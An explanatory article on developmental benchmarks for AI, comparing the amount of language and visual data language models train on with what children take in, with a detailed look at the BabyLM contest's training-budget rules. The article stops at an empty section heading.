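# Developmental benchmarks for AI: measuring machine learning against the years of experience a child needs

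## What it means to hold a machine to a child's experience

A developmental benchmark judges a machine by how much experience it needs to learn, compared with a child. Researchers estimate how much a child has heard, seen or practised by a certain age, give a machine about that much, and check whether it can then do what the child can. Most of this work concerns language, where experience is fairly easy to count, but the same idea applies to video, games and driving. The interest comes from how much more experience machines need. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, a report on a contest in training language models on small amounts of text, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate that language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times more words than a child.

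A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It reads text as tokens, which are usually words but can also be punctuation marks or parts of words. Training stores what the model learns in its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the tokens in a large collection of text, and its parameters change slightly in response to its errors. One complete run through the collection is a pass, which engineers call an epoch. Training can involve several passes, and may involve hundreds if the collection is small. Developers often follow pretraining with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of one task.

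A benchmark is a standard test that lets researchers compare systems by their scores. A prior is whatever a learner brings to a task before seeing any data from it, such as a newborn's inherited expectations about solid objects, or a teenager's years of watching traffic before the first driving lesson. Sample efficiency describes how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Some people define intelligence as sample efficiency, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

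### Two ways to compare

In a fixed-data comparison, researchers train a model on a set amount of experience and measure how much it learns. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, recommends this design for finding out how a model's architecture affects what it learns, since the amount of data cannot explain differences between models that were all given the same amount.

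In a fixed-skill comparison, researchers choose a level of skill, s, and count how much experience each learner needed to get there. The result is a ratio:

data gap at skill s = (data the model needs to reach s) ÷ (data the child needs to reach s)

A gap of 1 means that the model and the child learn equally efficiently, and a gap of 1,000 means that the model needs a thousand times as much experience as the child.

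These two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose that, on a hypothetical 100-item vocabulary test, a child starts slowly and speeds up, while a model starts well and loses a fifth of its remaining errors with each doubling of its training text.

| Words of input | Child's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 10 | 25 |
| 5 million | 25 | 40 |
| 10 million | 50 | 52 |
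| 20 million | 80 | 62 |
| 160 million | – | 80 |

A researcher who sets the budget at 5 million words finds the model well ahead of the child, 40 items to 25. A colleague who sets the threshold at 80 items finds that the model needs 160 million words, eight times the child's 20 million. Both are correct, because they are looking at different parts of the same two curves. With a threshold of 25 items, the colleague would have found that the model needs only half as much text as the child.

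Suppose two people compare a model with the same child, who has had 20 million words of experience. They agree on who is ahead but can still disagree about how far. Given the same number of words, the model scores 62 to the child's 80, which sounds close. The gap sounds much larger when described as the model needing eight times as many words to reach 80, because its learning curve is flattening and the last 18 points take a lot of data. If the curve levelled off permanently below 80, no amount of data would be enough, but the model would still have a respectable score at 20 million words.

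The learning curves of children and language models seem to differ in shape. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a growth model to parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. The model includes an exponent that equals 1 if each word a child hears contributes equally to learning at any age, and exceeds 1 if later words contribute more. The estimates for five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, while the comparable figure for small language models that Frank trained on speech to children was around 1. Parents' reports also reflect how well a child can talk, so part of the acceleration may come from speaking getting easier. Still, any single figure for the data gap depends on the age and level of skill chosen for the comparison.

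### Three meanings of "learning speed"

When people say that children learn faster than machines, they usually mean that children need less experience. Machines take much less time. Frank estimates that a child takes about three years to hear 24 million words, and a computer can process the same text within hours. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that the parts of the machines of his day already worked at about a thousand times the speed of nerve cells.

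Computation is a third quantity, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, distinguish it from the number of parameters and the size of the training data, since a developer can trade these off against one another. Experience and computation are most easily confused when a model trains on the same text more than once. Ten passes over 100 million words of distinct text expose the model to a billion words in total and take ten times the computation of a single pass.

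A rule that limits one quantity need not limit the others. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) limit both the text and the total exposure of contest entries but leave computation uncapped, partly because, on some estimates, the entries use no more computation than a child's brain has available. A result about sample efficiency is therefore weak evidence of whether a model was quick or cheap to train.

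### From the child machine to a definition of intelligence

Turing came to the idea while considering how to program a computer to converse like an adult. He estimated that writing the program by hand might take sixty people fifty years. He proposed instead to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He attributed the adult mind to its initial state, its education and its other experience. He hoped the initial state would have "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets," and he assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the program would take about as much work as educating a human child.

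The idea for the benchmark comes from that assumption, though Turing didn't propose to test it. He did describe something close to a modern experiment, in which the experimenter teaches one child machine, sees how well it learns, then tries another to see if it learns better. The machine's structure corresponds to heredity, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. If the experimenter also gives each machine the same education, the experiment is a fixed-data comparison between machines.

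Turing saw that a machine would match a child only roughly. Without legs, for example, it couldn't go out and fill the coal scuttle. He thought such differences mattered less than they seem, and cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education can work wherever teacher and pupil have some way to communicate with each other.

Another kind of test, easily mistaken for this one, also starts from Turing's child machine. In *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) gave LaMDA, a finished Google language model, twelve classic child psychology experiments rewritten as text, without trying to match its experience to a child's. In pilot work LaMDA cited published papers about the experiments, so the team changed the names and made-up words in them. Such a test can show how a finished model handles a child's problem, but not how much experience the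 model needed to reach that level.

The linguist Tal Linzen's *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) made the amount of experience an issue for language models in particular. It criticized leaderboards, which publicly rank systems by benchmark score. BERT, a model from 2018, had trained on 3.3 billion words, and T5, from 2019, on roughly 130 billion. T5 scored more than 20 points higher on a popular test of language understanding, though the two had similar designs and differed mainly in scale. Such rankings don't separate how well a model learns from how much text it was trained on, so a model that learned unusually well from a few dozen million words would have looked like a failure.

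Linzen proposed standard training datasets, with separate leaderboards for smaller and smaller portions of them, including some below 100 million words. He wanted both for several languages, with models learning each language from scratch, as children can. He excluded parameter count and computing time because he considered them separate from how a model generalizes.

One existing objection to comparing word counts was that children don't learn from text alone. They also look at things, handle them and talk back, so the comparison may be meaningless. Linzen agreed that children learn from more than text, but he found it unclear whether any plausible amount of seeing and doing could offset the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion. He suggested training models on images and other input to find out. That seems the right response to such measurement worries, since it tests the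 objection by experiment.

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, had made a similar complaint about AI in general. Developers can "buy" high skill at almost any known task, he argued, with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, and the skill then reveals little about intelligence. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalize to. Each task contributes the expected value of

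skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average of these contributions, weighted by how much the evaluator values each task.

The terms have exact meanings. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task at the chosen level of skill, and H(S) its length. Let H(S | x) be the length of the shortest program that produces S with x as its input, which measures how much of the solution is still missing for someone who already has x. Then:

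priors = [H(S) − H(S | system at the start)] ÷ H(S)

experience = the sum, over all training steps, of [H(S | system at that step) − H(S | system at that step, new data)] ÷ H(S)

generalization difficulty = H(S | system at the start, shortest program that is optimal in training) ÷ H(S)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with. Experience is the relevant information from training that is new to the learner. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing after combining the initial system with the simplest behaviour that would have been perfect in training. It is zero when that behaviour also works on the new cases.

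Experience in this sense is the amount of data a learner needs to learn from, rather than the number of words it receives, so irrelevant data adds nothing. If two learners sit through the same lesson, but one gets everything it needs from the first ten steps while the other needs a hundred, their experience covers ten and a hundred steps respectively. Nobody can compute this amount exactly in general, so benchmarks count words, hours of video or minutes of play, which are cruder measures.

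Chollet's measure of intelligence also has priors in the denominator, which makes comparisons with children difficult. He wanted machines and humans to start with similar knowledge, and he based his model of human priors on a theory that infants have inborn notions of objects, agents, number and space. A fair comparison should therefore adjust for knowledge of the world that children inherit, but not for inherited learning strategies, which he considered part of the intelligence being measured. He admitted that the boundary between the two can be fluid.

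His rules in effect compare two systems at a fixed level of skill. The systems must be able to learn the same range of tasks, start with similar priors, and both be able to reach the chosen threshold. The more intelligent system is the one that reaches it with less experience. He treated efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as alternatives that a researcher could add. He offered the definition as useful, without claiming that it was the only correct one.

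### Why researchers want such a benchmark

Wilcox and colleagues' strongest argument for training language models on human amounts of text is scientific. Many linguists have held that the speech children hear fits too many grammars, so children must be born with a preference for the right kind. If a neural network without this preference learns the right grammar from text, then learning that grammar without the preference is possible in principle. But the result would not refute the linguists' argument if the network had read thousands of times more sentences than a child hears, because the extra sentences may contain the decisive evidence. Web-scale collections may even include linguistics textbooks that explain the disputed examples.

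Cost is another reason. Large training projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which excludes most university groups and, as Wilcox and colleagues point out, makes even rich organizations wary of ideas that might fail. Small runs let people check what others take for granted. Warstadt and colleagues give the example of the share of words that BERT's training procedure hides for the model to guess. By some accounts, this basic setting stayed poorly tuned for years, while hundreds or even thousands of papers relied on the procedure.

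Proponents also want a measure that more data alone cannot raise. If researchers compete only on performance, the easiest way to improve is to add text, and nobody has much reason to work on models for languages with little text. A cap on data prevents researchers from adding text without limit, but it leaves other ways to raise scores. Gul and colleagues report that higher scores in the 2024 contest were associated with more computation, which was one reason for the later limit on repeated passes.

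Frank has questioned how much a test with capped training data can establish. In 2023 he worried that even the best architecture might fail without high-quality data, such as coherent conversation about the here and now. A low score would then reflect the data rather than the architecture. He also suspected that the tests create part of the apparent gap between children and models, since psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of support, while engineers give models complicated ones.

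Patel doubts the comparison on commercial grounds. A company can train a model very wastefully and still profit because it spreads the cost over billions of uses, whereas no human could live long enough to learn that way. The argument is good for common office tasks, for which developers can collect examples in bulk. It is weaker for jobs where unfamiliar problems keep coming up, which Patel says include software engineering.

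## Counting what a child takes in

Nobody has counted every word a child hears, so researchers record some of the child's days, estimate the number of words in those recordings and scale up to the full period. They have less data on sight, so they estimate visual input by multiplying the number of fibres in the optic nerve by a guess at how much information each one carries.

### Words from day-long recordings

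The standard tool is LENA (Language Environment Analysis), a small recorder that a child wears all day in the front pocket of specially made clothes. Software sorts the audio into adult speech, the child's own sounds, other children, overlapping voices, television, noise and silence. It then estimates the number of adult words without recognizing them, using a statistical formula based on the consonants and vowels it detects in clear stretches of adult speech. On 70 hours of audio that people had transcribed, the estimated total was only 2% too low. The labels for individual stretches are much less reliable, at 68% to 82% accuracy, so some of the mistakes must cancel out.

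Warstadt and colleagues take their estimate of a child's input from LENA recordings of 329 English-speaking families around Denver. The 3,213 usable recordings each lasted twelve hours and covered children aged 2 to 48 months. On an average day, a child was within earshot of about 12,300 adult words, or 4.5 million a year. The daily count stayed roughly level after the first five months, so multiplying the yearly figure by a small child's age is reasonable.

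Warstadt and colleagues estimate from this research that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. They multiply by twelve because they treat the start of adolescence as the cutoff, and they round the resulting 24 to 84 million words up to 100 million. Even at the top rate, a child would hear 91 million words by age 13, which is consistent with their statement that children hear fewer than 100 million by that age. They estimate that children hear 10 million words in their first two to five years.

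The recordings stop at age four, which weakens the estimate. Two-thirds of the twelve-year total is extrapolated from toddlers at home to children who spend their days at school and can read.

Frank gives bounds instead of an average. He puts the upper bound for speech at about a million words a month, or 60 million by age 5 and 200 million by age 20. Where children hear little language, he estimates about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age 5 and 30 million by age 20. He estimates that reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, so a literate 20-year-old may have taken in 400 million words in total. A child who read at that pace from age 8 to 13 would get 50 million words from books, almost as many as the Denver average implies for thirteen years of listening.

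A much denser record now exists for a few children. In *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026) describe putting cameras and microphones in the main rooms of fifteen American homes and recording for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. For eight infants, they used software to find the minutes when the infant was in a room where someone was speaking, and to transcribe the sound from that room's clearest microphone. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained models on these transcripts, which run to roughly 6 to 27 million words per child. The totals differ partly because the usable recordings cover 14 months of some children's lives and up to 34 months of others'.

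One of these children heard about 10 million tokens a year, more than twice the Denver average and near Frank's upper bound of 12 million. Different counting methods probably explain some of the gap with Denver. LENA's count leaves out other children, overlapping voices and anything too faint to register clearly, while a transcript of the room can include whoever is talking.

The software's transcript contained only 59% of the words that a human transcriber wrote down for the same clip. But a second human did no better, at 55%, because so much household speech is faint or partly audible. The totals also leave out speech at night, on outings and in rooms without microphones. I would not rely much on the second digit of any of these numbers.

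Hours are the natural unit for models that learn from sound. Raviv and colleagues obtained figures of 3 to 7.5 hours of speech a day per child, or roughly 1,100 to 2,700 hours a year.

### Which families, and which speech

Some children hear far more words than others. In the Denver sample, the families' daily averages had a standard deviation of about 4,300 words. If those averages followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the children heard between 3 and 6 million words a year. Children whose mothers had a university degree heard about 14,800 words a day, compared with about 11,400 for children whose mothers had not finished high school.

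How researchers sample a family's talk can matter more than these differences. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* summarizes the best-known home study, in which Hart and Risley (1995) had researchers visit 42 families once a month. Hart and Risley projected a gap of 30 million words by age four between poor and better-off children. The visits lasted an hour and often fell in the early evening, when families talk a lot, so extrapolating to the whole day probably inflated the totals. In the day-long Denver recordings, the gap between the most and least educated groups was about 4 million words. It reached 30 million only between the most talkative 2% of families and the least talkative 2%.

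Across the home studies in the same review, average counts ranged from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour. At twelve hours a day, that is 4.3 million to 12 million words a year.

Bergelson et al. (2023) analysed more than 40,000 hours of audio from children up to age four in many countries. Children who heard more adult talk made more speech-like sounds, but their families' socioeconomic status did not predict how much they vocalized. This suggests that word counts measure something relevant to development, though talkative children may also draw more talk out of adults.

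It is harder to decide whether to count speech between other people, which both LENA and Warstadt and colleagues include. *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* reports that children in every group studied heard more speech between adults than speech addressed to them. Leaving out speech between adults would therefore cut the total by more than half and widen the differences between cultures. Warstadt and colleagues note that the amount of speech addressed to children varies tenfold or more across cultures and social groups. For example, among children under three, the share of speech addressed to them differs almost tenfold between Chicago and Yucatec Maya communities in Mexico.

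The evidence on whether children learn from overheard speech is mixed. Among 29 Spanish-learning toddlers from low-income families, those who heard more speech addressed to them had larger vocabularies, but those who overheard more did not. In experiments, however, children have learned words from conversations they were not part of.

For comparisons with language models, it seems better to count all speech within a child's earshot, because a model's training text is also counted in full, including a great deal that teaches it little. If children learn language only from speech addressed to them, they are even more efficient learners than the usual figures imply.

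### Words by age, against current training text

Many companies keep the size of their training data secret, so the comparison relies on those that publish it. A contributor to the LessWrong forum (June 2026) lists four models with downloadable weights: DeepSeek-V3 with 14.8 trillion tokens, Llama 3.1 with 15 trillion, Qwen 3 with 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout with 40 trillion. Scout's total includes images, so the table below uses Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. At the common estimate of three-quarters of a word per token, Llama 3.1 trained on about 11 trillion words and Qwen 3 on about 27 trillion.

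The low and high columns use Frank's monthly bounds for speech, and the middle column uses the Denver average. Each ratio is the model's word count divided by the middle estimate, with the results for the high and low estimates in brackets.

| Age | Low | Middle | High | Llama 3.1 ÷ child | Qwen 3 ÷ child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 million | 9 million | 24 million | 1.3 million (470,000 to 4.7 million) | 3 million (1.1 million to 11 million) |
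| 5 | 6 million | 22 million | 60 million | 500,000 (190,000 to 1.9 million) | 1.2 million (450,000 to 4.5 million) |
| 13 | 16 million | 58 million | 156 million | 190,000 (72,000 to 720,000) | 460,000 (170,000 to 1.7 million) |
| 18 | 22 million | 81 million | 216 million | 140,000 (52,000 to 520,000) | 330,000 (125,000 to 1.25 million) |

The ratios range from 52,000 to 11 million, so people can choose assumptions that produce the small or large number they want. The choice of bound for the child's input changes the ratio tenfold, the choice between age 2 and age 18 changes it ninefold, and the choice of model changes it by a factor of 2.4. Better recordings could narrow the bounds on the child's input, but they cannot determine which age to use.

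Still, no plausible choice makes the difference small. Even if an 18-year-old grew up in a very talkative home and also read 100 million words, Llama 3.1 would have had about 36,000 times as much text.

These ratios compare total input. They don't measure how much more data a model needs than a child to learn the same skills, because the two learn different skills. A model trained on trillions of words can answer questions about law or chemistry that no 13-year-old could, and some of its training text went into learning those subjects.

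The totals also grow whenever developers find more text. When Frank estimated a difference of three to five orders of magnitude in 2023, one of his examples was Chinchilla, whose training set of about a trillion tokens was 2,500 times the input of his literate 20-year-old. For Qwen 3, the ratio is 90,000. It is higher because Qwen 3 was trained on more text, which is no evidence that models have become worse at learning.

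### How much a child sees

Children also look, listen and touch, and on some counts this makes them the ones with more data. The AI researcher Yann LeCun is the best-known proponent of the argument. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out his arithmetic for a four-year-old:

1. The child has been awake for 16,000 hours, or about 58 million seconds.
2. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, so there are 2 million in total.
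3. Each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, so the two eyes together deliver 20 million bytes a second.
4. Over four years this comes to about 10^15 bytes.
5. A large language model trains on 10^13 tokens, at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes.

LeCun concluded that the child has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. Under the same assumptions, the ratio rises to about 170 by age 12.

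The LessWrong contributor revised these assumptions and got a ratio of about 15 at age 12. The table shows each change and its effect on the ratio.

| Assumption | LeCun | Recalculation | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information per nerve fibre | 80 bits a second | 10 bits a second | divides it by 8 |
| Second eye | doubles the information | adds 20% | divides it by 1.7 |
| Time awake by age 12 | 173 million seconds | 200 million seconds | multiplies it by 1.2 |
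| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens | divides it by 4 |
| Size of a token | 16 bits | 4 bits | multiplies it by 4 |
| **Child's visual data ÷ training text** | **170** | **15** | |

Most of the difference comes from the rate per fibre. The two changes to the text cancel out because the corpus is four times larger but the recalculation counts a quarter as many bits per token. A token takes up sixteen bits on a disk, but much of that is redundant because English is fairly predictable. The recalculation assumes about one bit of information per letter and four letters per token. The ratio would be about 4 if the text were counted at its full stored size, but that would compare compressed vision with uncompressed text.

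The lower rate per fibre comes from an experiment on guinea pigs. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded electrical pulses from retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve, while showing the retina short films of natural scenes 60 to 100 times each. A cell's pulses vary as the scene changes, but they also vary between showings of the same film, and the variation between showings is noise. Subtracting the noise from the total variation leaves the information about the scene.

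Average rates for the different cell types ranged from 6 to 13 bits a second. The total for the guinea pig's roughly 100,000 cells is about 875,000 bits a second. A human retina has about ten times as many cells, which gives roughly 10 million bits a second, the figure Live Science reported.

This is much better evidence than a round number of bytes, but it has limits. Koch and colleagues added up the information from each cell as if it were independent, though they acknowledge that neighbouring cells partly repeat one another. The human figure also assumes that our cells send information at about the same rate as a guinea pig's. Other measurements collected in *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* range from about 2 bits a second, for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots, to 21 for one group of guinea pig cells. Using that range in the recalculation would give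 a ratio anywhere from 3 to 32.

Another reason fifteen may well be too high is that the estimate counts repeated sights as new each time, such as the bedroom a child sees every morning. However, the LessWrong contributor guesses that including hearing, touch and the other senses might double the total.

LeCun's own estimate of the child's data has also since fallen about tenfold. In a newer version of his comparison, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he puts all the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual data at about 10^14 bytes each. Replacing 10 bytes per fibre with 1 byte would produce that drop, and 1 byte, or 8 bits, is within the range that Koch and colleagues measured.

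A deeper problem is deciding where to measure along the path from the eye to the mind. According to *The restless brain*, about 10^10 bits a second fall on the retina, but only 10^6 leave through the optic nerve and 10^4 reach the input layer of the visual cortex. Its figure for the optic nerve is ten times lower than the estimate from Koch and colleagues. At the far end, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that human behaviour, from perception to action, proceeds at about 10 bits a second.

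The choice matters enormously. Over the same twelve years, and against the same 40 trillion tokens at 4 bits each, the ratios would be:

| Where to measure | Bits a second | Child's total ÷ training text |
|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | 10^10 | 12,500 |
| Optic nerve, LeCun's original rate | 1.6 × 10^8 | 200 |
| Optic nerve, LessWrong recalculation | 1.2 × 10^7 | 15 |
| Optic nerve, *The restless brain* | 10^6 | 1.3 |
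| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10^4 | 1/80 |
| Behaviour | 10 | 1/80,000 |

The optic nerve is a sensible place to measure what the brain can learn from, since everything a child sees passes through it. But the eye discards most of the raw input before it reaches the nerve, and developers also filter text before training a model. No measurement captures a child's visual input and a model's training text at exactly the same stage of processing.

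The comparison also leaves out part of what models receive. In a reply to the LessWrong post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that many frontier models train on images as well as text, so the total should include image data. He did not know how many bytes this would add but guessed it would be a lot. He also wanted the chart to include blind and deafblind people, since they grow up with far less sensory data and are about as capable as anyone else.

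## Turning a childhood into a training budget

A researcher who accepts 100 million words as a childhood's worth of language must still decide whether a model may read the words twice, whether it gets print or sound, and whether a larger model may help it. Each of these decisions can make learning much easier or harder. The BabyLM contest is a useful example because its entrants need written rules. Its two main English tracks are Strict, which allows up to 100 million words of training text, and Strict-Small, which allows up to 10 million.

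### Repetition

A child hears most sentences once, while a model with little training text is usually trained on it several times. BabyLM has run both with and without a limit on the number of passes. In *The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*, the 2024 call for papers, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues let entrants make as many passes as they liked. They argued that networks tend to need several passes over small datasets, that people can keep learning from memories of what they have heard, and that a limit might rule out good ideas. Their own trials suggested that more than a couple of passes would bring only minor gains.

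Entrants then found that more passes over the training text did raise scores, so in 2025 the organizers capped total exposure, counting repeats, at 100 million words for Strict-Small and 1 billion for the other tracks. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) argue that dozens or hundreds of repeats are implausible for a child, even if memory allows some learning after the first hearing, and that unlimited passes favour teams with more computing power.

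Strict allows a model at most ten passes over 100 million words. The table converts this training into years of a child's listening, using the Denver average of 4.5 million words a year and Frank's upper bound of 12 million.

| Way of counting | Words | Years at the Denver average | Years at Frank's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (each text once) | 100 million | 22 | 8 |
| Exposure (every reading) | 1 billion | 222 | 83 |

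If this model only just matched a child who had heard 25 million words, the data gap would be a factor of 4 by the first count and 40 by the second.

The cap is set in words, not passes, because a "pass" can mean different things. In 2025 the organizers' own image-and-text models trained for four passes, but each pass covered the plain text once and the captioned images four times. Each pass therefore came to 250 million words, for a total of 1 billion, and the models trained on every caption sixteen times.

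Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) consider even ten passes too generous. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, they object that a child gets the data only once and that the organizers never justified their argument from memory. They are right that ten is arbitrary, but one would be too, because the sleeping brain replays some of the day's experience and nobody knows how many passes that replay equals.

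Exact repeats also teach a model something different from rewordings of the same passage, even though both can use up the same amount of exposure. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, added either exact repeats of passages or restatements in other words to a model's training text. They then measured how much having the original passage in view helped the model predict words in a restatement. Training on restatements increased this benefit relative to a model trained with neither addition, while training on exact repeats reduced it by about the same amount.

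Counting repeats can even change which learner seems to need more data. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) compared newborn chicks with a type of neural network for images. The chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one, rotating through 60 degrees on a screen. The team rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, moved a simulated chick around it, and trained networks on 80,000 images from the simulated chick's viewpoint. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognize the object from new angles.

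The researchers estimate that a chick takes in about 430,000 images on its first day, assuming it learns from ten images a second and sleeps half the time. At that rate it would see 3 million in a week, almost 40 times the number in the network's dataset. But the network went through its dataset 100 times, so it processed 8 million images, more than twice the chick's total for the week. Pandey and colleagues matched the surroundings instead of the number of images because the field has no established way to count images across animals and machines.

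### Form

The same conversation can reach a model as text, as a string of speech sounds or as a recording. Text is the easiest to learn from. *A Statistical Model for Word Discovery in Child Directed Speech* (2018) points out that speech has no equivalent of the blank spaces between written words, so a child has to work out where each word ends. In *Are word boundaries useful for unsupervised language learning?* (2022), models trained without word boundaries did worse, and using boundaries guessed by software recovered only part of the loss.

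Spelling also helps, because a written word looks the same every time. A spoken word varies with the speaker's voice, speed and intonation, and with background noise (*DP-Parse*, 2022). Some researchers compromise by converting text into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and removing the spaces that mark word boundaries, as in *From Babble to Words* (2024). The result still lacks accents and other natural variation.

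Models that learn from sound need significantly more data to match text models, according to *BabyLM's First Words* (2025). Many of these models train on audiobooks, which are much clearer than a recording from a family kitchen. Under BabyLM's rules, words in audio count towards the budget just as written words do, so entrants who choose sound take on a harder task with no extra allowance.

The same number of words can also hold different amounts of content in different languages, so for the 2026 track in English, Dutch and Chinese, Gul and colleagues adjust the word counts by how much storage the same content takes up in each language. 100 megabytes of English corresponds to about 105 of Dutch and 99 of Chinese.

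Designers must also decide what the text should contain. BabyLM's 100-million-word collection includes about 28 million words of conversation with children. Most of the rest comes from children's books, film subtitles and an encyclopedia in simple English. Entrants may substitute their own text. Bazin and colleagues calculate that transcribed speech made up about 19% of the 2024 winner's training data. They found no agreement on how much of the data should be speech, and they found that the proportion had no consistent effect on grammar test results.

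When language is paired with images, a model can learn from the form of the data which words go with which sights. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured this in several datasets in *EgoBabyVLM*. They used an existing model to score how well each piece of language fitted its image, then shuffled the pairs and scored them again. Their index is 0 if the true pairs fit no better than the shuffled ones, and 1 if the two sets of scores don't overlap. Captioned photographs scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19, and video from cameras on infants' heads 0.01.

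People may talk to babies about yesterday or the neighbours rather than what is in view, whereas a caption describes its picture. Lin and colleagues trained the same two kinds of model on captioned images and on infant video. On two-choice questions about words and pictures, the models trained on captions scored 62% and 67%, while those trained on infant video scored 51% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A training budget measured in hours or images would count the two datasets as equal.

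### Order

Children tend to hear simple sentences before complicated ones, but engineers usually shuffle training data. BabyLM entrants can choose the order, and many have arranged text from easy to hard by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity. Bazin and colleagues report that these hand-made orderings haven't consistently helped. Orderings based on how each piece of text affects the model have had larger effects, but they may not resemble anything in a child's life.

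The evidence for keeping short stretches in order is better. When Yang and colleagues shuffled segments within each short training excerpt, keeping the words and the amount of training the same, the model's average over seven tests fell from 44.1 to 43.1. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on head-camera footage from one child. Models that learned from video developed more accurate representations of objects than those that learned from the same footage as still images.

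An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), a program with full knowledge of the learner chose training examples from footage of four one-year-olds playing with toys. It picked continuous stretches with the same toy, whereas random sampling would have jumped between toys. A designer who wants to shuffle data from a childhood should probably keep each scene or conversation intact and shuffle only the order in which they appear.

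### Activity

Children choose where to look, and they can ask again when they don't understand. A model that trains on a recording gets what another learner chose to look at, along with answers to that learner's questions. Pandey and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, in which the chicks produced their own training data by moving around, while the networks received images in a preset order.

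In 2025 BabyLM added an Interaction track, in which a larger model could act as a teacher. The organizers' example worked as follows:

1. The student model received the first 256 tokens of a passage and wrote a continuation.
2. The teacher, a version of Llama 3.1, corrected the continuation for grammar, coherence and relevance.
3. The student trained on the corrected text.
4. The student then trained to prefer the teacher's version to its own.

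They repeated this for 20 rounds, using new passages each time. The rules let the student receive up to 100 million words, from the teacher and ordinary text combined, and write up to 100 million of its own. In 2026 the organizers merged the track into Strict and Strict-Small, partly because none of its entries had beaten those in Strict.

Under the 2026 rules, the words a model writes count towards its exposure, but the usual estimates for children leave out the child's own speech. A model that generates a lot of text therefore uses up its allowance faster than a child who talks a lot would.

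### Outside help

The teacher in that example came from a family of models trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Suppose such a model writes 100 million words of clear, varied stories for a student. The student's budget includes only those words, but the teacher's choice of words, facts and examples draws on about a hundred thousand times as much text. The student gets some of the benefit of that text even though its budget leaves it out.

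Giving a model a teacher isn't unfair in itself, since parents also know far more language than their children, but no parent has read trillions of words. Under BabyLM's rules, some kinds of help count in full toward the training budget and others only in part.

| Kind of help | BabyLM's rule | What the budget leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer or grammar tool that learned from text | The tool's training words count | Nothing |
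| Text from a larger model | The text counts | The larger model's training data |
| Scores from a larger model | At most 100 million scores in Strict and 10 million in Strict-Small | The larger model's training data |
| A larger model's full predictions | The larger model's training words count | Nothing |
| Image encoder that learned from pictures alone | Allowed | The pictures |

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. It can carry information about which strings of letters often occur together, because it usually learns this from a large collection of text. An image encoder turns pictures into numbers that another network can use. In 2024 the organizers supplied the output of an image encoder called DINOv2, so entrants started with the results of visual learning that a word count would not include.

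The rule on full predictions concerns distillation, in which a student model learns to copy the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, whereas a teacher with the 16,384-token vocabulary that Yang and colleagues used supplies 16,384 probabilities at each step. Counting the teacher's training words toward the budget rules out any large model as the teacher.

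The boundaries can look odd. Gul and colleagues say an entrant may use an approved larger model to label nouns and verbs, but not an off-the-shelf program made for the purpose. Yet the larger model may well have learned from far more text.

EgoBabyVLM, the challenge that Lin and colleagues built around their infant video, is stricter. Entrants may train only on its 863 hours of recordings, with no other images, video, text or audio, even to set an encoder's starting parameters. They can still benefit indirectly from outside data, because Lin and colleagues transcribed the speech with WhisperX, a speech recognizer trained on vastly more speech than these cameras recorded. A model that reads the transcripts doesn't have to learn to recognize words by ear.

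The designer's knowledge also helps a model, and no contest counts it. Yang and colleagues' entry had the highest overall score on the public Strict-Small leaderboard on 8 September 2026. An autonomous AI research system had devised the entry's training text, architecture and training methods through a long series of experiments. The word limit applied to the final model, but the search for a good design could use as many trial models as the team could run.

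### Starting point

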